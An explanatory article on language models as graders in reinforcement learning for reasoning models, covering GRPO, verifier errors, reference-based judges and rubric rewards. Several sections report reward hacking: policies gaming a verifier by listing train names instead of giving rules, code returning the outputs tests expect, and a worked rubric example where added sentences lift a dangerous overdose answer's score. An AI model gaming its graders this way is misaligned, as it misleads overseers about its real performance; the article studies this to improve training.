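# Language models as graders of free-form answers in reasoning training

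## Why reasoning training used programs as graders, and where programs fall short

A large language model is a neural network that writes text a fragment at a time. It first learns by predicting the next fragment in a huge body of existing text. Developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model, called the policy during this training, writes answers, a grader gives each answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. Reasoning models, which write out long working before answering, owe much of their skill in mathematics and programming to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an answer earns reward when an automatic check finds it correct. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models, introduced the name.

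The verifier is whatever carries out the check. In early RLVR it was typically a rule-based verifier, a hand-written program that tests whether the policy's answer matches a reference answer, which is stored with the question and assumed correct. This works for a sum but fails for a diagnosis or a legal opinion, so developers have been giving the job to language models, called model-based verifiers or judges. Judges can grade far more kinds of answers than programs can, but policies in training have found ways to fool them, a problem developers had hoped to avoid by using programs.

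### One training step

For each math question in a batch, the policy generates several answers, with some randomness so that they differ. The verifier marks each answer 1 or 0. The algorithm compares the answers to the same question and shifts the policy toward those marked 1 and away from those marked 0. Training then moves on to the next batch.

Reasoning training produces too many answers for people to grade. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question, which makes about 5.3 million graded answers. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

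The algorithm was group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). It turns the marks for one question into an "advantage" for each attempt, which sets how strongly the update favors or discourages that attempt:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. (The full formula also limits how far the policy can move in one update and how far it drifts from a reference copy of itself.) If all eight attempts get the same mark, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such a group of attempts silent. On a collection of 215,608 math problems with known solve rates, they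 put the share of silent groups of eight at 44%. They also proved that the standard deviation of the marks sets the strength of the update, which is therefore greatest when the attempts split evenly between right and wrong.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to reduce computation. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization, needs a second network about as large as the policy to predict future reward, whereas GRPO uses the group average. GRPO's formula doesn't depend on what assigns the grades, and the paper took its rewards from a trained neural network rather than a program. A developer can therefore replace a program with a judge without changing the rest of the training loop, but the algorithm can't detect a bad grade.

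A verifier can err by accepting a wrong answer, which is called a false positive, or by rejecting a correct one. The false positive rate is the share of wrong or empty answers it accepts, and recall is the share of correct answers it accepts.

The way GRPO calculates advantages makes false positives especially harmful on hard questions. If all eight attempts are wrong and graded correctly, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. If the verifier wrongly accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, well above the +1.73 each right answer earned in the previous example, and the other seven get −0.38. The policy then becomes more likely to repeat whatever was peculiar about the accepted answer. Low recall instead penalizes right answers. If the verifier rejects one of two right answers, that answer's advantage drops from +1.73 to −0.38, and the policy learns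 to avoid a correct solution because of how it was written.

### Learned reward models and how policies outran them

Before RLVR, the usual grader was a learned reward model. Developers showed people pairs of answers, asked which they preferred, and trained a neural network to predict the choice. The network's score was the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The score estimates human approval, and it is accurate only for answers somewhat like the ones people compared. A policy trained against it for long enough drifts toward answers that score well for the wrong reasons.

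Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the drift in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and called its score the "gold" reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and trained policies against the smaller models. The gold reward rose and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept improving. It followed the curve d × (α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence (a standard measure of how far the policy's output has moved from where it started) and the constants α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1, and training past that point makes the policy worse.

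Bigger reward models and more comparison data gave better gold scores. An explicit penalty for drifting from the starting policy did not measurably improve the gold score reached at a given distance from it, though Gao and colleagues warned that this could depend on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since fitted a new law that relates the effect to the amount of preference data, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard.

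DeepSeek said it kept learned graders out of its reasoning training because of reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing the task better. The company wrote in *DeepSeek-R1* that neural reward models "are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning", and that retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the pipeline.

The paper's evidence for that is indirect. It includes a plot in which the reward climbs while the model's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, declines. But the grader in that plot is a model of helpfulness, trained on preferences between answers to non-reasoning questions, and was never meant to judge whether mathematics is correct. *DeepSeekMath* had trained against a learned reward model on about 144,000 math questions, and the result beat its starting model on every benchmark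 reported. So a learned grader can be useful over a modest run, and DeepSeek's worry was about long ones. DeepSeek did train the final DeepSeek-R1 model against reward models for general conversation, but it used the preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because more steps risked reward hacking.

*Tulu 3* makes a more direct comparison between training with the correctness check alone and training with a reward model's score added to it. The check alone gave better results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and less noisy results overall.

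### The case for programs, and its limits

Roitman (2026) argues in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that the key advantage of verifiable rewards is the "absence of reward model error". A fixed program computes the reward, so there is no flawed learned model for the policy to exploit. A program that checks whether the final answer is 42 gives the same result regardless of how confident or long the response is. It also gives the same verdict on the same string at step 10,000 as at step 1, however strange the policy's writing has become. If the check captures the task, the policy can increase its reward only by answering more questions correctly.

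The claim depends heavily on the "if", and Roitman allows for one way that condition can fail. An answer may pass the check without being correct, as when a policy writes code that simply returns the outputs the tests expect. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), notes that people often assume RLVR is robust because its signals are objective, but objects that the signals are also narrow. A check on the final answer ignores the working, so a lucky guess with made-up reasoning earns full marks.

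Models can game the programs that grade them, as Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. They gave models descriptions of trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and asked for the rule that separates them, such as "a train carrying a red car goes east". The program checked only whether the proposed rule gave every listed train the right label. Models trained with RLVR, including GPT-5 and Olmo 3, sometimes listed the eastbound trains by name instead of giving a rule. To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and checked the answers again, which breaks a list of names but not a real rule. With GPT-5-mini, the number of these shortcuts rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high. The models in the study that had not been trained with RLVR produced none.

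That comparison could reflect many differences between the models, so they also trained two copies of the same model, changing only the verifier. With the original verifier, a gap opened partway through training between the reward the model received and the reward it would have received after renaming, and the gap kept growing. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero. The tests cover only one kind of logic puzzle, but the controlled run shows that the original verifier caused the gap. It also shows an advantage of using programs as graders, since a better program can fix a flaw once someone finds it.

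Verifier errors are hard to detect. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes conditions under which average reward rises while real performance falls, and proves that the complete record of a training run gives no advantage in detecting the errors the verifier let through. Detecting them requires auditing a sample using correct labels from an outside source. Researchers also disagree about how much false positives matter in practice. According to *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), some think RLVR tolerates them and any hacking comes from the model's earlier training, while others think RLVR amplifies hacking that was barely present at first.

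### What a program cannot mark

DeepSeek chose questions for its reinforcement learning to suit the program that checked the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 26,000 math problems, each with a number, an expression or an equation as its answer. The company left out proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. The 22,000 science questions, mostly chemistry and biology, are all multiple choice. For writing, the paper says that dependable rewards are difficult to build, and it calls scaling pure reinforcement learning to such tasks an open challenge.

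Multiple choice is a poor substitute for most professional work, where people have to state a conclusion in their own words. Programs quickly run into trouble grading such answers because the same answer can be worded in many ways. If the reference answer is "3 hours" and the policy writes "180 minutes", a program that compares strings marks this wrong unless it converts the units first. To match "sodium chloride" to the reference "NaCl", it needs a table of chemical names. In a law question, the reference might be "The claim is time-barred" and the policy's answer "The plaintiff sued after the limitation period had run out." These state the same conclusion, but nobody can write a table that covers every way to phrase it. Counting shared words would be worse, since "The claim is not time-barred" differs from the reference by one word and means the opposite.

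Even in mathematics, a checking program can reject a right answer because of its formatting alone. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) shows one rejecting f(x) = 2x because the policy had put a box around it. Developers have improved such programs, and *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) measured recall between 0.78 and 0.95 for two common ones on math datasets. Programs do worse outside mathematics. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a project to train reasoning across many subjects, a rule-based verifier accepted only 22.2% of the answers in a sample of 50,000 that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. Gemini probably passed some wrong answers, so this figure is not an exact measure of recall. But the misses were, as expected, most common in answers that were lists or free text.

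### Two jobs for a judge

A language model can replace the program in two ways. The first keeps the reference answer, and the judge reads the question, the reference and the policy's answer, then decides whether the two answers agree in meaning. This is easier than solving the question. A judge that could never have worked out the limitation period can still recognize that both sentences about it reach the same conclusion. DeepSeek itself used a judge this way to pick examples for a later stage of ordinary supervised training, having its DeepSeek-V3 model compare some answers with their references and label them correct or incorrect. There the judge only filtered finished answers. In RLVR the policy trains against the judge's verdicts for thousands of steps, so it has many chances to learn what the judge will accept.

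The other way doesn't assume a single right answer. If a patient describes new chest pain and asks what to do, many different replies would be good, and no single stored answer can represent them all. Instead, someone writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, usually for that one question. One criterion might be that the reply advises the patient to call emergency services, another that it includes a question about current medication. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is calculated from the weighted marks. The reward can be wrong even when the judge marks every criterion correctly, because a reply may meet them all and also contain dangerous advice that the rubric doesn't cover.

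## How a model compares an answer with a reference

A judge needs one language model call to grade an answer against a reference. The training program puts the question, the reference answer, the policy's answer and instructions for comparing them into a prompt template. The judge continues the prompt with a verdict, which the program turns into a number. This number replaces the rule-based verifier's mark in the advantage formula.

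### The prompt

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompt used for training on school and university exam questions. It instructs the judge to compare the final output of a solution with the reference answer and write YES if they match and NO if they don't, "with no additional words, punctuation, or explanation". An unclear or incomplete solution counts as NO. That rule should stop an empty answer from earning reward, though judges don't always follow it.

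In this setup, the program gives the judge only the last non-empty line of the policy's response. The *General-Reasoner* team cut the input further, to a short answer that a program extracts from the response. The prompt in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) instead contains the entire response for the judge to evaluate, with the reference answer as added context.

A judge that reads the full response could detect made-up reasoning behind a correct answer. But this is harder than comparing two answers, and the policy can use far more text to sway the judge.

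### From verdict to reward

The simplest conversion is a binary reward:

reward = 1 if the verdict is YES, otherwise 0

This throws away some information. Before writing each fragment of text, called a token, a language model computes a probability for every token it could write next. A soft reward uses the probability of the YES token directly:

reward = P(YES | question, reference answer, response)

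In their 2025 preprint, Su and colleagues score an answer as P(YES) when the judge's verdict is YES and as 1 − P(NO) when it is NO. Any other verdict scores 0. The two expressions are equal unless the judge assigns some probability to a third token.

Suppose a question asks how long a journey takes, the reference answer is "3 hours", and the policy makes four attempts. With made-up probabilities and the GRPO formula, the rewards and advantages would be:

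| Policy's answer | Binary reward | Advantage | Soft reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 minutes | 1 | +1.00 | 0.92 | +1.44 |
| about 3 hours | 1 | +1.00 | 0.55 | +0.42 |
| 2 hours 50 minutes | 0 | −1.00 | 0.10 | −0.83 |
| 5 hours | 0 | −1.00 | 0.03 | −1.03 |

The binary reward treats the first two answers as equally good, while the soft reward favors "180 minutes" because the judge had higher confidence in it. That helps if the lower confidence in "about 3 hours" reflects a real flaw in the answer. If some phrasings are just harder for the judge to match with the reference, the policy learns to use the phrasings the judge matches more easily.

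Soft rewards also change what happens when every attempt is wrong. With binary rewards, four wrong answers all score zero and produce no update. A soft judge might score them 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is tiny, so the advantages come out at +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The policy then moves toward the first answer, which the judge rated as almost certainly wrong.

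Su and colleagues normalize rewards in the same way, but with the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch that contains the answer.

If the batch also contains accepted answers, the near-zero scores stay close together and none of them gets a large boost. The researchers then subtract a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, to limit the damage from the judge's errors.

### Where the YES-token score came from

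Using the probability of a "yes" as a score comes from work on a different problem, getting better answers from a model through best-of-N. In this method, the model writes N solutions, a verifier scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. In 2024 the verifier was usually discriminative, meaning a language model trained as a classifier to output a single number for each solution. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) pointed out that a discriminative verifier makes no use of the model's ability to write.

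They instead treated reward modeling as next-token prediction, the task language models are already trained on. Each training example contained a problem, a solution, the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and the word Yes or No. After training, the probability of Yes served as the score. Because the verifier still generated text like any other language model, they could also include correct solutions in its training data to train it to solve problems as well as check them.

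A model can also reason before giving a verdict. In one grade-school problem, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both. The solution being checked gave the total as $8. A discriminative verifier scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier checked it line by line, found that the total should be $16, and scored it 0.0015.

Written reasoning can itself go wrong, so Zhang and colleagues had the verifier check each solution several times and averaged the results:

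score = (1/K) × the sum of P(Yes) over K separate checks

They normally used K = 32. They call this majority voting, although it averages probabilities rather than counting votes. On a harder algebra problem, a wrong solution that made an error in simplifying an expression received an average of 0.438. The discriminative verifier had given the same solution 0.827.

A 9-billion-parameter verifier choosing among solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. Verifiers trained only on grade-school problems also raised the share solved on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 28% to 44.6%. Language models prompted to act as judges without being trained to do so generally did worse. In these experiments, the verifier picked the best of a fixed set of solutions, and no policy was trained on its scores.

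Zhang and colleagues used reference solutions only to produce training data for their verifier, which checked solutions without a reference. They had first considered asking a model to check solutions and keeping the reasoning that ended in the right verdict, but a guess is right half the time, so a lot of bad reasoning would pass that filter. A model that could see a correct solution wrote better explanations of what was wrong with a faulty one, and the verifier was trained on those explanations.

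### What the reference answer contributes

Best-of-N verifiers have to search a solution for mistakes because a user's new question has no reference answer. Training questions come with reference answers, so the judge can instead check whether the model's answer is equivalent to the reference.

Su and colleagues offer some evidence that a judge can compare an answer with a reference without being able to solve the question. They had two models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o, grade the same answers using the references, and measured the agreement between the models with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was above 0.86 for mathematics and above 0.88 for university questions spanning many subjects. Taking a majority vote over several Qwen verdicts made little difference, so the researchers used one verdict per answer.

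Qwen answered only 22.6% of the university questions correctly itself, yet it agreed closely with GPT-4o when grading answers to them. This agreement doesn't prove that either model graded accurately, because both could have made the same mistakes. But such close agreement would be hard to explain if grading required solving the questions.

Testing equivalence can still take some work. One question in the *General-Reasoner* data asks for the equation of a line in space, and the reference answer is x = 4 + 8t, y = 1 + 2t, z = 17 − t. A policy could also correctly write x = 12 + 8t, y = 3 + 2t, z = 16 − t, which describes the same line from a different starting point. The judge needs enough algebra to see that the two answers match, but it doesn't need to know how to find the line.

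The reference also has to be right, since a judge that follows a wrong one will penalize correct answers. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), a report by the Chinese company ByteDance on a reasoning model, describes how the company looked for wrong references. It had strong models answer each question several times. If their answers agreed with one another but not with the reference, or if the models needed very little reasoning to reach them, the company treated the reference as suspect and sent the question to human experts.

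### A small verifier trained on a large model's verdicts

Using the 32 checks per solution from *Generative Verifiers* in reinforcement learning would take a great deal of compute. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run involved about 5.3 million graded answers, which at 32 checks each would require about 170 million calls to the judge. Even one call per answer takes a lot of compute with a large model, so Su and colleagues trained a verifier with 7 billion parameters (7B) to imitate one with 72 billion.

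The researchers started with two large collections of Chinese exam questions, which they translated into English with GPT-4o-mini. One held 773,000 questions in school mathematics. The other held 638,000 university-level multiple-choice questions, which the researchers made free-form by removing the wrong options and keeping the right one as the reference answer. Only 60.3% of the mathematics problems and 45.4% of the university questions had a single-term numerical answer that a rule could verify. In the mathematics test set, the references averaged between 34 and 54 words depending on the school level, compared with a single word in GSM8K.

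To build the verifier, Su and colleagues took 20,000 questions from each of the two collections and trained a 7B policy on them, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The policy answered each question four times, which produced 160,000 answers with verdicts. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict the verdicts. Because the policy improved during training, the answers varied in quality and some were messily formatted, which they thought might make the verifier more robust. They excluded the 40,000 questions from later experiments.

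Fine-tuning the 7B verifier improved the policy trained with it. That policy scored 62.5% in mathematics, compared with 58.8% for the policy trained with an off-the-shelf 7B judge. The 72B judge produced a policy that scored 62.7% under the same algorithm as the fine-tuned verifier.

For the main experiments, new policies were trained from Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from each collection. The table gives accuracy (%) with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each attempt with the average of the other attempts at the same question.

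| Test questions | Before training | Rule-based reward | 7B verifier, binary | 7B verifier, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 43.4 | 58.5 | 63.0 | 62.9 |
| University, all subjects | 15.0 | 26.3 | 28.1 | 30.0 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 16.3 | 28.2 | 29.3 | 31.0 |
| Social sciences | 14.9 | 27.9 | 29.0 | 32.0 |
| Humanities | 15.2 | 27.4 | 33.3 | 35.6 |
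| Applied sciences | 13.3 | 22.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 |

The verifier outperformed the rule in every field, with the largest gap in the humanities. Soft rewards made no real difference in mathematics, and Su and colleagues suspect this is because the judge's confidence was nearly always very high. On the university questions, soft rewards helped with two of the three algorithms tried. With the third, REINFORCE++, the 7B verifier's binary and soft rewards performed equally well.

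The verifier's advantage over the rule grew with more data. As the number of training questions increased from 20,000 to 100,000, accuracy on the university test rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the verifier and fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule, close to the policy's starting accuracy. The verifier was not trained on NaturalReasoning or WebInstruct, two collections of general reasoning questions, but policies trained with it on these datasets still scored about 10 points higher than policies trained with the rule.

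These comparisons probably make the verifier look better than it is, because the rule was crude. It checked whether the reference text appeared somewhere in the policy's answer, which is a poor test when references run to dozens of words. A policy can also pass such a check by listing several possible answers, which may explain the decline with more data, but the preprint doesn't establish the cause.

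The bigger problem is that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct graded the final tests after also supplying the verdicts used to train the 7B verifier. A policy that learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes in training could therefore have exploited the same mistakes in the tests. The 72B model's close agreement with GPT-4o makes this less worrying, but the two may no longer agree on answers from a policy trained for thousands of steps against a judge.

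### General-Reasoner

*General-Reasoner* mostly avoids that problem because several of its main tests are multiple choice and don't need a judge. It also used an even smaller verifier, with 1.5 billion parameters.

Its question set began with WebInstruct, about 5 million items collected from educational websites and forums. The team went back to the original pages and kept only questions with a human-written answer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then picked out those with a short, clearly verifiable answer, which left about 1 million. Mathematics was overrepresented, so the team dropped mathematics questions below university level. Gemini 2.0 Flash then attempted each remaining question eight times. The team removed questions that the model always got right, as too easy, and those that it always got wrong, as probably broken. About 230,000 questions remained, in subjects including physics, chemistry,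 finance and the humanities. The last filter must have removed some sound questions that were too hard for Gemini.

The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on Gemini's attempts and its verdicts on them. The resulting verifier reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's short answer, writes out some reasoning, and finishes with "true" or "false". It accepted 78.7% of the 50,000 answers that Gemini had judged correct, while a rule-based verifier accepted 22.2%. This test favors a model trained on Gemini's verdicts. It also can't measure false positives, because it includes no answers that Gemini had rejected.

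The reward had two additions to the verdict. A response from which the program couldn't extract an answer earned −0.5. A correct answer earned 1 minus a penalty for differing in length from the reference:

penalty = 0.05 × min(10, |length of reference − length of answer|)

The team included the length penalty to discourage overly long output, but it can halve the reward for a correct answer written as a full sentence. In one of their examples, the reference is just "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr", while the policy's answer states which pressure belongs to which of two alcohols. The verifier accepts this answer, but the length difference would reduce the reward to 0.5. But the penalty also discourages padding answers with text aimed at the verifier.

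Training used GRPO on several base models, for up to 700 steps. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 47.7% to 58.9% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. It gained 17 points in chemistry, 12 in physics and 11 in health, but only 8 in history and 7 in law. On SuperGPQA, a graduate-level exam covering 285 disciplines, it improved from 26.7% to 34.2%.

Training on the mathematics questions alone produced most of the MMLU-Pro gain. It raised the same model's score by 9.2 points to 56.9%, compared with a gain of 11.2 points from the wider question set. The wider set made more difference on SuperGPQA, where the model trained only on mathematics reached just 29.8%.

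The team also compared the two kinds of verifier by training Qwen3-4B for 120 steps with each. The model started at 51.6% on MMLU-Pro and reached 58.1% with the rule-based verifier and 60.1% with the model-based one. The differences were smaller on SuperGPQA (30.1% against 30.5%) and in mathematics (50.0% against 50.4%). Although the rule-based verifier had missed most of the correct answers in the Gemini sample, training with it produced about three quarters of the MMLU-Pro improvement seen with the model-based verifier. The rule-based run leveled off at around step 60 while the other kept improving, so a longer comparison might have shown a larger gap.

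### How developers describe their own graders

Two companies have reported comparing a judge that reasons before its verdict with one that doesn't. In *Kimi k1.5* (2025), Moonshot AI describes training two graders for mathematics, both of which read the question, the reference answer and the response. One, a discriminative verifier, output a single number. The other wrote out its reasoning step by step before giving a verdict. Each had about 800,000 training examples. In manual spot checks, the first was right about 84.4% of the time and the second 98.5%, and Moonshot used the second in training.

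ByteDance's Seed-Verifier follows a set of principles written by people and answers YES or NO. Its Seed-Thinking-Verifier reasons at length before answering. The company trained this second grader by reinforcement learning, treating grading as another task with a checkable result. The two scored similarly on training examples, at above 98% and above 99%, but on 456 answers labeled by people, Seed-Verifier scored 82.7% and Seed-Thinking-Verifier scored 99.3%.

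That second comparison overstates the usual difference, because ByteDance chose the 456 answers from cases that the plain version couldn't handle reliably. For example, the plain version sometimes accepted 2^19 and 524288 as equal, which they are, and sometimes didn't. According to *Seed1.5-Thinking*, written reasoning also makes the grader harder to hack but takes a significant amount of GPU time. The report gives no measurement of the effect on hacking.

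Su and colleagues got useful training from one-word verdicts, and they consider it an open question how much reasoning a judge needs just to compare two answers. The two company reports suggest that reasoning helps in mathematics, where seeing that two expressions are equal can require a calculation. Moonshot's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, however, because its graders also differed in output format and training data.

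Both companies also changed their question sets to make grading more reliable. ByteDance rewrote multiple-choice questions to require short written answers, so that the policy couldn't guess, and reworked some mathematics problems to have whole-number answers. Moonshot left out multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions. For general questions, it had a model guess the answer eight times without reasoning, and dropped the question as too easy to hack if any of the eight guesses was right.

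## How a model grades an answer against a rubric

Selecting questions with short answers makes grading more reliable, but it leaves out much of what people ask language models to do. When a question has many good answers, the judge uses a rubric instead of a reference answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to marking in education and distinguishes those that score an answer on several scales from those that check it against yes-or-no criteria. Rubric rewards mostly use yes-or-no criteria, which leave the judge less to decide.

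Physicians wrote the grading criteria for HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 clinical conversations for testing models. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later used criteria of this kind to compute the reward in reinforcement learning.

### From criteria to a reward

The judge marks each criterion 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

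reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of criteria, c is the mark for each one and w is its weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so the maximum reward is the same for a question with twenty criteria as for one with seven.

Gunjal and colleagues point out that RLVR is the special case of rubric grading with one criterion, correctness, which has weight 1. The same formula covers both, but rubric marks may be much less reliable because a criterion such as "explains the risks clearly" depends on the grader's judgment, whereas a program can check whether an answer is 42.

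Some rubrics also list faults, which have negative weights. The total must then be divided by the sum of the positive weights alone, or a perfect answer would score above 1. HealthBench scores are calculated this way, and *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026), a study of a medical assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, points out that they can fall below zero.

Gunjal and colleagues avoided negative weights in training by rewording each fault as something to avoid. A criterion about misinformation became "The response avoids misinformation", with a positive weight. Under GRPO, the rewording makes no difference if the judge marks both wordings equally well. It adds the same amount to every attempt at a question and enlarges the divisor, but GRPO cancels both effects by subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

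It does reduce the risk of getting a sign wrong. One criterion in their science data requires that an answer not make a certain mistake about ionic compounds, and has a weight of −1. Read literally, the criterion takes a point away from answers that avoid the mistake.

### A worked example

One question in the medical data is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, a buildup of acid in the blood. The reference answer multiplies his base deficit, a laboratory measure of the excess acid, by his weight and by 0.3. This gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous.

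The table applies four of the rubric's seven criteria to two invented answers:

- Answer A: "Give about 150 mEq over the first four hours, then repeat the blood tests. Correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous."
- Answer B: "40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780, so give 780 mEq over the first four hours."

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula (base deficit × weight × 0.3) | 5 | 0 | 1 |
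| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Says the base deficit indicates severe acidosis that needs cautious treatment | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Does not mention the risks of correcting too fast | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | | 5/12 = 0.42 | 4/12 = 0.33 |

The safe answer, A, scores only slightly higher than B, which prescribes about five times the recommended dose. Suppose B also said, "A base deficit of −40 indicates severe metabolic acidosis, which needs cautious treatment." That sentence would earn two points and raise B's score to 0.50, above A's. Adding that fast correction has risks would remove the penalty and raise B's score to 0.58. Neither addition changes the dose, so the patient would be no safer. If A and the revised B were the only two attempts in a group, GRPO would push the policy toward the overdose.

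Other additions deserve the points they earn. If answer A explained that the usual formula gives 780 mEq for full correction, its score would double to 0.83, and a doctor could see where the smaller dose came from.

The three omitted criteria would help separate the answers, since one gives credit for explaining why the first dose is only partial. But even the full rubric doesn't deduct points for recommending 780 mEq.

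### One overall score instead of a sum

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric at once and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which they rescaled to between 0 and 1. They call this implicit aggregation, and they call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. With an overall rating, the judge could mark answer B down for the overdose no matter how many sentences B added. The method also takes one call per answer instead of one per criterion. But a developer can't trace a low rating to a particular criterion, and the judge's biases can affect the reward more.

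Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights brittle and hard to tune, though easier to interpret.

### Who writes the criteria

OpenAI models wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Each prompt contained the question, its reference answer and an instruction to write 7 to 20 criteria, each labeled essential, important, optional or a pitfall. For the weighted sum, the weights of these labels were set by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively.

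To find out how much the reference answer contributed, they trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others. All the policies in this table trained on overall ratings from a judge:

| What the judge used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Neither a rubric nor a reference | 23.9% |
| A reference only | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, written without a reference | 32.0% |
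| A model-written rubric, written with a reference | 35.9% |
| A physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

Rubrics written without a reference answer helped about as much as reference answers alone, and combining the two helped more. Rubrics written by physicians did no better than those a model wrote from reference answers. Writing rubrics at large scale therefore looks practical, but someone still has to supply good reference answers.

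The choice of criteria mattered more than their weights. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, while removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. Removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models write poor pitfalls because writing good ones requires anticipating the mistakes a policy will make.

Models can also leave out a key requirement when they write a rubric. In *C2* (2026), annotators checked 80 rubrics written by a model with 8 billion parameters and found that 17 had this flaw. After the model had trained on rubric writing, 8 of 80 did.

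### Results in medicine and science

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, with 16 attempts per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one baseline, the judge rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric or reference answer. In another, it rated them against the reference answer. A third used the same four criteria for every question, including being concise and containing correct information.

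Training with question-specific rubrics and overall ratings produced relative gains over the first baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam. It also beat rating against a reference by a small but consistent margin. The generic criteria did worse than question-specific ones because they missed what each question required.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the medical gain could come from learning what the judge scores highly, as in Su and colleagues' tests. The gain was much smaller on the multiple-choice exam.

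Rubrics also helped a weak judge in training. When Qwen-7B-Instruct was the judge, the policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without them. When the judge was a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family, the scores were 25.0% and 24.9%. The benefit didn't shrink steadily as judge size increased.

### Checklists taken from instructions

A user's request often contains its own criteria, such as a word limit or a required language. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) generated checklists for 130,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots. Smaller models first wrote responses of varying quality. A larger model then listed the ways a response could fail, turned these into yes-or-no questions and gave each question a weight from 0 to 100.

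Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored each response on each checklist item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores. For items that code could check exactly, such as whether a word appears, they also ran a program and included its result in the average. When the request was to translate a greeting into Spanish, the judge without a checklist gave 100 both to a correct translation and to a garbled string in several scripts. With a checklist, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the garbled string 0.

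Viswanathan and colleagues used these scores to pick the better of two responses, then trained the policy to prefer it using direct preference optimization, which learns from a fixed set of such pairs. Unlike with GRPO, the policy therefore couldn't keep adjusting to the judge during training. Even so, early models sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so the team added a criterion to every checklist to discourage this.

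Checklist training was the only method tested that improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five benchmarks. On InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, it raised the score from 78.1% to 84.1%, while training with the same judge but no checklist lowered it to 76.1%. But on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, a policy trained with a conventional reward model won 44.8% of comparisons, against 36.2% for the checklist policy. Scoring also took a lot of computation, about four days on eight H100 processors.

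### Rubrics written on a large scale

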